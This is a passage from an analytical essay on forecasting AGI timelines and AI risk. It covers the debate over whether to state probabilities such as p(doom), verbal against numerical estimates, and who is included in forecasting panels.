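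LEAP, for example, asked superforecasters, experts and the public when AI would beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, had announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched the baseline. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that "parity" here means the scores are statistically indistinguishable. AI therefore hasn't clearly beaten the baseline yet, but it has come close before any of the three median dates.

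The implications for forecasting skill are less clear. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play the result down, but its objections are sensible. The human baseline dates from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions. Many of those are about weather, sport and finance, where plentiful data helps a machine. New systems enter every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the human baseline by luck. Some superforecasters who predicted an early win for AI also said it wouldn't mean much.

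Records are therefore most useful for questions like those the forecasters have already been tested on. For next year's benchmark scores or AI revenue, the recent trend is a good starting point, and there is reason to be wary of experts who expect it to flatten, because experts have repeatedly been wrong about this. For the date of AGI, the record is mainly a reason not to be confident that it is far off.

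Some forecasts that bear more directly on AGI will soon be due. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that a probability of about 6%. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he does say so, but the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 if he doesn't, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

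## Deciding whether to state a probability

Forecasters' records give little reason to prefer one AGI date to another, which raises the question of whether anyone should state a probability at all. The best-known argument against doing so is about catastrophe, not timelines. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They do not object to researchers or companies making such estimates for their own use.

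### Where a probability can come from

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a government that restricts people, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, has to justify the restriction to those who lose by it. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because other people can ignore them. But if a government restriction rests on a probability, someone has to show where the probability came from, and they think there are only three possible sources.

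One basis for a probability is past frequency. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the crashes of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases that supplies a base rate. Choosing the class takes judgement, but for car insurance the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. Choosing is harder in politics. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, so a forecaster who wanted a base rate for Greece leaving had to choose between failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. For extinction through AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of those cases involves anyone building a superintelligent machine or losing control of one, which is what the forecast is mostly about.

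A probability can also come from theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI research and politics. Even a shared model may not produce similar estimates. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

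That leaves judgement as the basis for a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can in principle have probabilities for unique events, but they call the AI estimates guesses, and the estimates do vary as guesses would. In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more after months of discussion, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

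A good record might justify trusting a forecaster who can't explain a number, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no one can tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never states a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion for the Brier score.

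Those figures depend heavily on the problem's setup. The two forecasters answer different questions, and only 1% of the questions are about events with a true chance below 1%, so luck on the rest hides the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. The practical point still holds because nobody has 1,000 settled forecasts of that kind about AI, but the obstacle is a shortage of suitable questions rather than a flaw in scoring.

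Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates run too high, partly because people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They also argue that the logarithmic score gives unsure forecasters a reason to aim high, since it penalizes a mistaken 0% infinitely and exaggeration hardly at all. The scoring argument is weaker than it looks. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1 in 10,000 gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%, and a bet on the event would also be worth about 5% of its payout to them.

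They advise anyone who does use these figures to trust superforecasters over AI experts. That advice now looks worse for forecasts of AI progress, because the experts did better on the tournament's four AI questions, and nobody can check it for forecasts of extinction.

### How much of this applies to timelines

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting AI milestones is worthwhile, and much of their argument is weaker when applied to the timing of AGI.

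Some relevant frequencies are available. Researchers have measured how fast test results, revenue and computing power have grown, and how often those trends have continued for another year. But different reference classes can give opposite answers. To estimate the chance of AGI by 2030, a forecaster could look at past predictions that machines would soon do everything people can. All those whose deadlines have passed have failed. The forecaster could instead look at recent years, in almost all of which the length of tasks that AI can complete kept growing quickly. Neither class is obviously right, but the forecaster can at least explain why the present resembles one more than the other.

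Timeline models also contain quantities that researchers can measure a few years later. Narayanan and Kapoor object to models that assume AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, and that assumption is shaky. But when Cotra's 2020 report turned out to have the wrong rate of algorithmic progress, readers could find the mistake and work out how it affected the forecast date. Such quantities are much harder to find in estimates of extinction risk.

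The problem with tiny probabilities mostly disappears. People who disagree about AGI by 2035 typically say things like 10% and 50%, and a few dozen independent questions can tell forecasters that far apart from each other. (Independent questions about AI are scarce, of course.)

Timeline forecasts have a different weakness. People may disagree about whether the predicted event has happened. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate because the question defined parity by results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they thought the definition was so watered down that the forecast was of little use for policy.

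Their demand for justification applies in full when a date is the reason for a costly policy. A rough date is good enough for a government deciding how often to survey the labour market. But if the government halts frontier development because it expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027, AI companies and their customers can reasonably ask how it arrived at that date. The government could honestly answer that the date came from a model that was badly wrong about the latest data and was then corrected for it, but not everyone will accept that answer.

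### What follows from not knowing

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman argues that everyone makes claims about the future, including people who call a risk "negligible", and that numbers make those claims easier to compare. Numbers also let people follow a changing situation. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, the forecast rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some news outlets were still publishing articles saying that it would not.

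The Ukraine example shows that probabilities can be useful for a unique event, but that question had a deadline about a year away, and forecasters had a stream of news about troops. Forecasts of next year's AI revenue are similar, unlike forecasts of extinction by 2100.

Hickman also gives an invented example in which two people's reactions to an event are more informative than their starting estimates. One puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the other at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and now raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%.

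The first person's numbers are inconsistent, though. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, already gives a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction, ten times the original estimate. To be consistent, the estimate after an attack could be at most one in 10,000. People evidently find it hard to handle very small probabilities, even when arguing in favour of them. But nobody could have caught the mistake if the example had said "very unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely".

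Another objection is that uncertainty is also a reason not to be confident in inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Hickman asks by how much, and a commenter on their essay asks how they can know this if such forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same commenter suggests that policies should also help if the risk is high.

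Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes the general form of the mistake, which is to conclude that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Scott Alexander wrote it in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the results of a radical new technology and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander shows how little base rates help here. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But by his count, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one and wiped it out about a dozen times, which suggests a risk of about 100%.

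Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, so they see no need to examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk. This is a respectable political principle, and it can support leaving AI unrestricted when nobody knows the risk. But the further claim that restrictions would make things worse is a forecast, so it needs evidence like any other forecast.

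### The quarrel over p(doom)

Some of the sharpest critics of p(doom) believe the danger is real. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of that danger. He wrote that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties, and that they then started trading p(doom) instead. He thinks people use the number mainly as a marker of identity, like "some sort of weird astrological sign". He adds that most people lack the calibration training to give a meaningful number, and that forcing an intuition into a number may damage the intuition.

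His best objections are that the risk depends on what people do, and that people with the same number may have very different models. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if companies race and 5% if governments agree to slow them down, and thinks agreement is 30% likely. Their p(doom) is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5%, or 29.5%. Someone else puts it at 29.5% whatever governments do. Both give the same p(doom), but the first person has a strong reason to work for an agreement and the second has none.

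Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters on the post found that question hard to interpret. They wanted to know whose policy it was and how low the probability of extinction had to be to count as prevention. One commenter thought it would be "crazy" to discuss AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate, and considered timelines even more useful because decisions depend on them more directly.

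The date of AGI also depends on what people do, but forecasters can account for this by stating their assumptions about it. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts what will happen if nobody deliberately slows development.

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King complains that people use the term for many different events. Some mean extinction at any time in the future, and others include nuclear war or climate change. Someone who thinks that today's methods won't produce AGI, but that real AGI would be very hard to control, might give a high number for 2100 and a low one for 2030. King also thinks the term puts off the general public, who find explicit probabilities strange, especially when the claim itself is strange. He advises naming the exact event when talking to people who are used to probabilities, and using plain phrases such as "it's risky" with everyone else. Naming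 the event takes only a few more words and removes most of the ambiguity. Plain phrases give up the precision of a number to get a better hearing, which may suit a campaigner but not someone who wants a forecast.

How a question is asked can greatly change the probability people give, as the blogger titotal illustrates in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, participants first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

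titotal blames anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain answer to drift towards whatever number a person has just seen. The percentage format could be an anchor too, because people seldom use percentages below 1. False modesty can have a similar effect. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may feel that it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption within 50 years, and so say 5%. That is about 700 times the scientific estimate of 1 in 14,000.

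Date estimates depend much less on how the question is asked. The ESPAI respondents put HLMI twice as far away under one question format as under the other, which is a serious problem but far smaller than a factor of 750,000. Part of the reason is that dates have natural limits, while a small probability can always get smaller. Hardly anyone thinks AGI will arrive next week, and a person who expects it in 2400 may as well say "not for a very long time".

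The post *In partial defence of p(doom)* makes a modest case for the term as a quick way to find out where someone stands. If an employee of an AI company says 80%, the author can go straight to discussing what people in that position should do. If the answer is below 1%, the conversation has to start with the basic arguments. The number also leads naturally to asking "why?", and it doesn't need to be well calibrated for this purpose. The author puts their own figure at about 80% and admits to being badly calibrated on such things.

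This seems right for starting a conversation, which needs only three or four rough levels of probability. A vague definition also does little harm if people clear it up in the next sentence. But the post also concludes that anyone below 1% is probably unfamiliar with the arguments or "dumb in some ways". That is a bad inference, because the median superforecaster in the XPT was still below 1% after months of reading and debate. And a number that is good enough to start a conversation becomes misleading when a journalist or an official quotes it without the conversation. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer a p(doom), saying that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

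### Betting odds and unmeasurable uncertainty

These arguments reflect an old philosophical dispute about whether a one-off event has a probability. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) notes that many people doubt it does, while others reply that every event is unique in some way, depending on the reference class.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in a 1937 paper, made the classic case for treating probabilities as credences and measuring them by bets. On this view, a unique event can have a probability because people can bet on it. Ramsey and de Finetti also explained why credences have to be consistent. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by 2035 and an 80% chance that it won't. They would pay $0.30 for a ticket that pays $1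 if it does and $0.80 for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they would spend $1.10 to receive $1 and lose $0.10 whatever happens.

This test catches only inconsistency. Someone who says 1% for AGI by 2035 and 99% for no AGI by then passes it, and so does someone who reverses the numbers. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes this the centre of its case against p(doom). It contrasts such numbers with the death rates that the merchant John Graunt worked out from London parish records in 1662, which anyone could check against the next year's records. De Finetti did explain how people with different beliefs come to agree. If they see many cases that they all regard as alike, such as tosses of the same coin, the evidence gradually outweighs their starting opinions. But there won't be a long series of AGI arrivals for people to learn from in this way.

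Betting is also an awkward measure of beliefs about AI. Ramsey himself pointed out that bets measure belief inexactly, since an extra pound matters less to a rich person and some people just like or dislike gambling. With AI, nobody could collect winnings on human extinction, and by the time a bet on AGI paid out, money might be much more or less useful.

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished probabilities calculated from a known set-up, such as dice, from those based on statistics and from "estimates" of situations too unusual to group with others. Narayanan and Kapoor's three sources are almost the same. Knight kept the word "risk" for what people can measure and called the rest "uncertainty". John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities about a European war, the price of copper twenty years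 later or the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote, but he added that people still have to act, and so behave as if they had done the calculation.

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* answers this tradition by arguing that such estimates are useful. If a team of skilled forecasters says there is a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, a trader who uses that figure will do better over the long run than one who uses 38%. Scott Alexander therefore sees little point in refusing to call it a probability. The argument is good for impeachments, where the team has a record, but weaker for AGI, because nobody has yet shown that traders or officials would do better over the long run by using one forecaster's date instead of another's.

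Alexander also argues that a probability needn't express how much a person knows. A coin known to be fair and a coin that may have any bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. He is right, but the difference between the coins matters once evidence arrives. After ten heads in a row, the chance of an eleventh is still 50% for the fair coin. For the other it is 11 in 12, or about 92%, if every bias was equally likely at the start. Similarly, of two people who both say 50% for AGI by 2035, one may have studied the subject for years and need a lot of evidence to move, while the other would change their mind after the next model release.

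The same essay says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Applied to dates, that rule produces inconsistent probabilities. A person who knew nothing about when AGI would arrive would have to give 50% each to the 2030s, the 2040s and the 2050s. These add up to 150%, but the total can't exceed 100% because AGI can first arrive in only one of those decades.

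### Giving a range

A forecaster can be honest about ignorance by giving an imprecise credence, which is a set or range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose someone thinks that anything from 1% to 30% is a reasonable probability for AGI by the end of 2028, and a ticket that pays $1 if it happens costs $0.10. At 1%, the ticket is worth $0.01, so buying it loses $0.09 on average. At 30%, it is worth $0.30, so buying it gains $0.20 on average. On the usual rule for ranges, an option is mandatory only if it is the better choice at every probability in the range, so this person may either buy the ticket or refuse it. They should buy it at any price below $0.01 and refuse it at any price above $0.30.

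This looks sensible for a single bet, but the main difficulty with imprecise credences is that they give too little guidance about what to do, and the problem grows when there is more than one decision. Suppose the same person refuses to buy the ticket for 0.10, and someone then offers to buy such a ticket from them for 0.12. At a probability of 1%, selling gains 0.11 on average, and at 30% it loses 0.18, so they may refuse that too. But accepting both offers would have made a profit of 0.02 whether or not AGI arrived. Anyone with a single probability would have accepted at least one, because every probability is either above 10% or below 12%. The philosopher Adam Elga uses a pair of bets like this to argue that credences should be precise.

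Defenders can answer that a person who sees both offers together should accept both, since that is better than refusing both at every probability in the range. But governments and companies usually face decisions one at a time, without knowing what the next will be. A cautious rule, such as judging each option by its worst probability, gives an answer each time, but it leads the person to refuse both bets and miss the certain profit again.

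Ranges also don't shrink as readily as people expect, and new evidence can even widen them. Suppose someone gives a range of 1% to 30% for AGI by the end of 2028, then sees evidence that is three times as likely if AGI is coming by then as it is if AGI isn't. Updating each end separately turns 1% into about 3% and 30% into about 56%, so the range widens from 29 points to about 53. Explaining why a range should stop at 30% and not 35% is also no easier than choosing a single number.

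Ranges can still be useful for communication. The person who posted Yudkowsky's thread recommends saying "somewhere between X and Y" instead of a figure more precise than one's belief, and this is usually good advice. But readers need to know whether the range represents the forecaster's own indecision, the spread of opinion in a group, or the results of running a model with different assumptions.

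### Words and numbers

A forecaster who doesn't give a number still has to use words such as "likely", which people interpret very differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites a 1967 study in which people took "likely" to mean 72% on average, and a 1982 study in which the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that different populations broadly agreed about most of them, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). The main exception was "possible", which people use for anything from 17% to 89%, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports. People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common and, at equal base rates, when its consequences are severe. This is a particular problem for forecasts about AI, because readers may take "a catastrophe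 is possible" to mean a higher probability just because the event is a catastrophe.

Such misunderstandings have had consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement.

Stating a probability in words instead of numbers can change people's behaviour even when they understand the words correctly. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 people in Britain lottery tickets that could win £2. Some participants saw the chance of winning as a number, such as 75%, and others as a phrase, such as "likely". Everyone then named the lowest price at which they would sell. At medium and high chances, those who read phrases asked for less, even if they translated the phrase into the intended number.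 The researchers compare this to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 finding that people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Vague wording seems to put people off in a similar way.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested how much accuracy vague wording loses, using 888,328 geopolitical forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. They sorted the percentages into a few categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores. With only two categories, for example, a 4% forecast becomes 25%. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty rises from 0.0016 to 0.0625.

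| Categories | Average worsening of Brier score, all forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as in the 2015 guidelines for US intelligence analysts | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three, as in "low", "moderate" and "high confidence" | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two, roughly "likely" and "unlikely" | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look very large partly because their original scores were so good that even a small penalty is a large share of them. For everyone else, using seven well-chosen categories lost very little accuracy, and most of the damage came from using only two or three. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 categories, or steps of roughly nine percentage points. Practice and an hour of training helped people make finer distinctions between probabilities, while education and skill with numbers made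 little difference.

People made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show whether precision helps over several years. Nobody has run a similar test on forecasts of AGI. If the best forecasters can distinguish probabilities only in steps of nine percentage points on questions about the next few months, it would be surprising if anyone could distinguish them more finely on a question about 2040. So there is a good case for saying "about 30%" instead of "unlikely", but hardly any for saying "32%".

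Using numbers to estimate probabilities can also make people more overconfident. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found this effect in survey experiments with national security professionals, especially among those whose estimates were least accurate. This supports letting people say "I don't know" when a survey or an interviewer asks for a figure. However, professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information, contrary to the common fear that numbers make people reckless.

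### When a number is worth giving

Someone deciding whether to state a probability, or whether to take one seriously, can try four tests.

1. **Could something observable change it before the event?** A forecaster who gives 40% for AGI by 2030 should be able to name a result in 2027 that would make it 25% or 60%. If nothing short of the event would move the number, nobody can learn from it or correct it.
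2. **Does it survive a change of format?** Forecasters can ask themselves for a percentage, then for odds, then for the year by which they would give even chances. If the answers differ by a factor of two, a range will do. If they differ by a factor of a thousand, there is no stable belief to report.
3. **Would words lose something that matters?** "Unlikely" covers both 5% and 25%, and a company deciding whether to prepare for AGI by 2030 might do different things in the two cases. If everyone involved would act in the same way at 5% and at 25%, the number adds little.
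4. **Is it more precise than the forecaster can justify?** Rounding to the nearest ten points is usually enough for AGI dates, except near 0% and 100%, where 1% and 10% are very different claims.

A forecast of AGI within a few years can pass all four. An unexplained p(doom) for the whole century usually fails the first two. A narrower estimate, such as the chance that a particular kind of system escapes a particular safeguard, can do much better. Beard and colleagues still think some quantification of existential risk is necessary, because people have to choose which dangers to work on. Rough comparisons may be enough for that choice, as long as nobody treats a gap between 3% and 5% as meaningful.

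A forecaster who gives a number should also state the event and deadline, the date of the forecast, what they assume governments and companies will do, whether the number comes from a trend, a model or a hunch, and what would change it. For example, a forecaster might write in December 2026: "If no government deliberately slows development, there is about a 40% chance that by the end of 2030 AI will outperform most professionals at nearly all desk work. I could defend anything from 25% to 60%. I am mostly extending recent trends, and I would go down to 25% if progress at the leading companies fell back to its 2025 pace by the end of 2027." Headlines will omit most of this, so the forecaster should publish the full version where readers of the headline can find it.

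## Judging whether the debate excludes people

Even when a forecaster has stated the event, the deadline and the assumptions, someone has still chosen that event, picked the people to ask and decided that they should answer with a number. Critics call the AGI debate exclusionary for at least five reasons:

- a narrow group chooses the questions;
- forecasting panels leave out disciplines and regions;
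- numbers and jargon make it costly to join in;
- talk of timelines crowds out the harms AI does now;
- confident dates make a contested project look inevitable.

Each of these complaints needs its own evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the rest. Most of the academic critics are attacking something other than forecasts, such as AGI as a research goal or the methods of people who study human extinction. Readers who apply those arguments to probability estimates are going beyond what the critics argued, and some of the arguments apply better than others.

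### Who chooses the question

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that no definition of AGI is neutral. Philosophers call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's definition counts economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less. One proposed test requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, suggested testing whether a machine can walk into an average American home and make coffee. One well-known scheme for grading progress towards AGI leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. The paper objects to presenting such choices as purely technical, but doesn't consider the choices themselves mistakes.

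The critics object to definitions of AGI and don't extend the objection to timelines themselves, but it carries over easily because a forecast date depends on the definition the forecaster used. LEAP's AGI question covers only non-physical work, so its panel could agree that AGI exists even if no machine can wash a patient or mend a roof. A care worker or a roofer would want to know a different date. Surveys can partly meet this objection by asking about many milestones, as the ESPAI does with its 39 narrower tasks, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

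Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make a similar argument about the study of existential risk. They were criticising their own field, as both worked at university centres that study the subject. They call the field's dominant approach "techno-utopian" and say it rests on three beliefs: that humanity should explore posthuman ways of living, that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that the far future should often outweigh the present. They think few people hold all three. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of moral theories that includes the second belief.

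These values affect the probabilities through the definition of a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom originally defined existential risk to include permanent technological stagnation. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six, but journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp worry that numbers make "personal intuitions and non-representative moral preferences" look objective.

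This is a good criticism of many p(doom) figures but a much weaker one of timelines, because whether a machine can do an accountant's job doesn't depend on the value of posthuman life. Even for p(doom), forecasters can avoid much of the problem by following Cremer and Kemp's advice to study extinction separately from the ethics of different futures. The XPT's organisers did roughly this when they asked about human extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity, events that people can recognise whatever their philosophy.

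Other critics focus more on the group than on its definitions. Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, says in *agi (disambiguation)* that the lingo, timelines and risk scenarios in AI policy all come from "50 people in a hyper-niche subculture", mostly in the Bay Area. Sun doesn't list them, and the number is presumably not a literal count. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the same community more systematically in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They treat forecasting as one of four ways the community develops and spreads its ideas, along with online community-building, research papers and prize competitions. A summary from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, adds that members work throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organisations, so they will continue to influence the global debate. The study comes closer than most academic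 work to criticising AI forecasting itself. It helps explain why forecasters share so many assumptions, but doesn't establish whether they are wrong.

Sun does not oppose forecasting, and also faults the critics in a footnote to the essay. Sun writes that many of them are so afraid of feeding the hype that they have given up their job of anticipating how technology may change society. Some people are missing from the debate because nobody invited them, and others because they thought it was silly, so invitations will help only with the first group.

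### Who sits on the panels

In Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, exclusion is one of six "traps" that the pursuit of AGI makes worse. It takes three forms:

- **Communities.** Most of the people whom AI will affect have no say in its goals. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a target that few of its users would have chosen.
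- **Disciplines.** AI researchers often ignore what psychologists and cognitive scientists know about intelligence, or ask specialists for narrow contributions without letting them help design the research. The media then repeat claims that AI can replace experts in some field without asking those experts.
- **Resources.** Even the best universities have a fraction of the computing power that large companies use, so the companies have more influence over what the field tries to build.

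This is an argument about who sets the goals of AI research. The point about resources applies least well to forecasting, since a forecaster needs only a laptop and spare time. Outsiders do lack the companies' unpublished data, but that is a different inequality. The point about disciplines is easier to apply because the big surveys publish who took part.

| Panel | Who took part | Who was largely missing |
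|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at leading AI venues | Anyone who doesn't publish AI research |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters and specialists in catastrophic risks | The public, except in a separate comparison sample |
| LEAP, at its launch in 2025 | Experts in computer science, industry, economics and AI policy; superforecasters; members of the American public | The public outside the United States; there is no expert category for historians, teachers or health workers |

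The XPT also drew heavily on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much of the research on AI risk. In the organisers' report, about 42% of the experts said they had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This supports the charge that the experts' p(doom) figures come from a narrow circle, though people who attend a meetup may not share the movement's views.

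LEAP's experts come from a wider range of professions, but not from a wide range of institutions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 41 of the panel's 76 computer scientists are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions. Of the 68 economists, 54 are professors. Twenty of the 76 people from industry work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute names ten policy organisations as the best represented, all of them American or British.

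But one of those ten is AI Now, a research institute that is among the fiercest critics of talk about AGI. Murphy and colleagues also include Arvind Narayanan, the critic of extinction estimates. So LEAP does include critics, at least those with a prominent position in one of its chosen fields, and the people it leaves out are mostly those without such a position.

Leaving out regions could matter more than leaving out professions. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America expected it in 74. All the respondents were AI researchers, so the gap wasn't between experts and laypeople. The 2023 survey found a difference in the same direction. More answers from Asian researchers would probably have made the dates earlier, although people sometimes assume that a wider debate would be calmer and produce later dates.

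### What it costs to join in

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King objects that the term p(doom) is ambiguous and has become a shibboleth, a word that marks its user as a member of a group. Some people who worry about AI quote a high number to show that they belong, while opponents dismiss them all as "doomers". King points out that campaigners warned the world about climate change and nuclear war while leaving explicit probabilities mostly to academics.

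King calls the essay "complete speculation", and its evidence is mainly a lot of arguing on Twitter. One commenter replied that believing AI might kill everyone sets people apart far more than the term does. This seems right, because changing the vocabulary won't win over a newcomer who finds the belief absurd, although it might win over one who is merely unsure.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to the debate over timelines more directly. *Enough about AI timelines* says that timelines can be "super scary to new people" who want to get involved, without helping them to act. Elmore thinks people enjoy discussing dates because it feels like a game with a right answer. She has seen some people drop promising projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something quicker and worse. In her view, people have known for at least two years that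 the risk is too high, so they should choose work that makes sense on any timeline and talk less about the date.

Elmore accepts that a good estimate can guide a person's work and attract attention, so the complaint is mostly about how much time the subject takes up. A commenter answered that most people, including many who may have to make important decisions, still don't believe that powerful AI is close, and that empirical forecasts have helped to get governments interested. The commenter added that timeline models sometimes give later dates than people hear from AI companies and at "Bay Area house parties". A model could therefore reassure someone who has heard only the earlier dates. Elmore replied that forecasts lead people to quibble over the numbers instead of facing the evidence. Neither offered data on how many newcomers the numbers attract or drive away.

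Using numbers can also open the debate to more people. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and job titles don't affect the score. Most of the superforecasters in the XPT weren't specialists in the subjects they forecast, yet they scored about as well as the experts across the 38 settled questions. If a historian gives a 5% chance to something that an AI company calls nearly certain, and it doesn't happen, the historian can point to a public result, whereas an essay expressing "deep scepticism" is much harder to score.

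Scoring makes forecasting fairer for people who take part, but building a record takes years of unpaid evening work, which is easier for some people to fit in than others. No record yet covers the arrival of AGI. Scoring also doesn't give forecasters a say in the questions, which somebody else writes.

Giving up numerical estimates wouldn't necessarily make the debate more open, because unquantified expert judgement excludes people too. If a minister picks three professors by reputation and asks for their impressions, less well-known people are left out, and nobody outside the meeting can tell how sure the professors were.

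Many ordinary people are willing to answer with numbers when asked. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science and medicine, collected responses from 1,022 members of the public, as well as 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. However, LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, and they are the least likely to be put off by a question that asks for a percentage.

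### Whether timelines crowd out present harms

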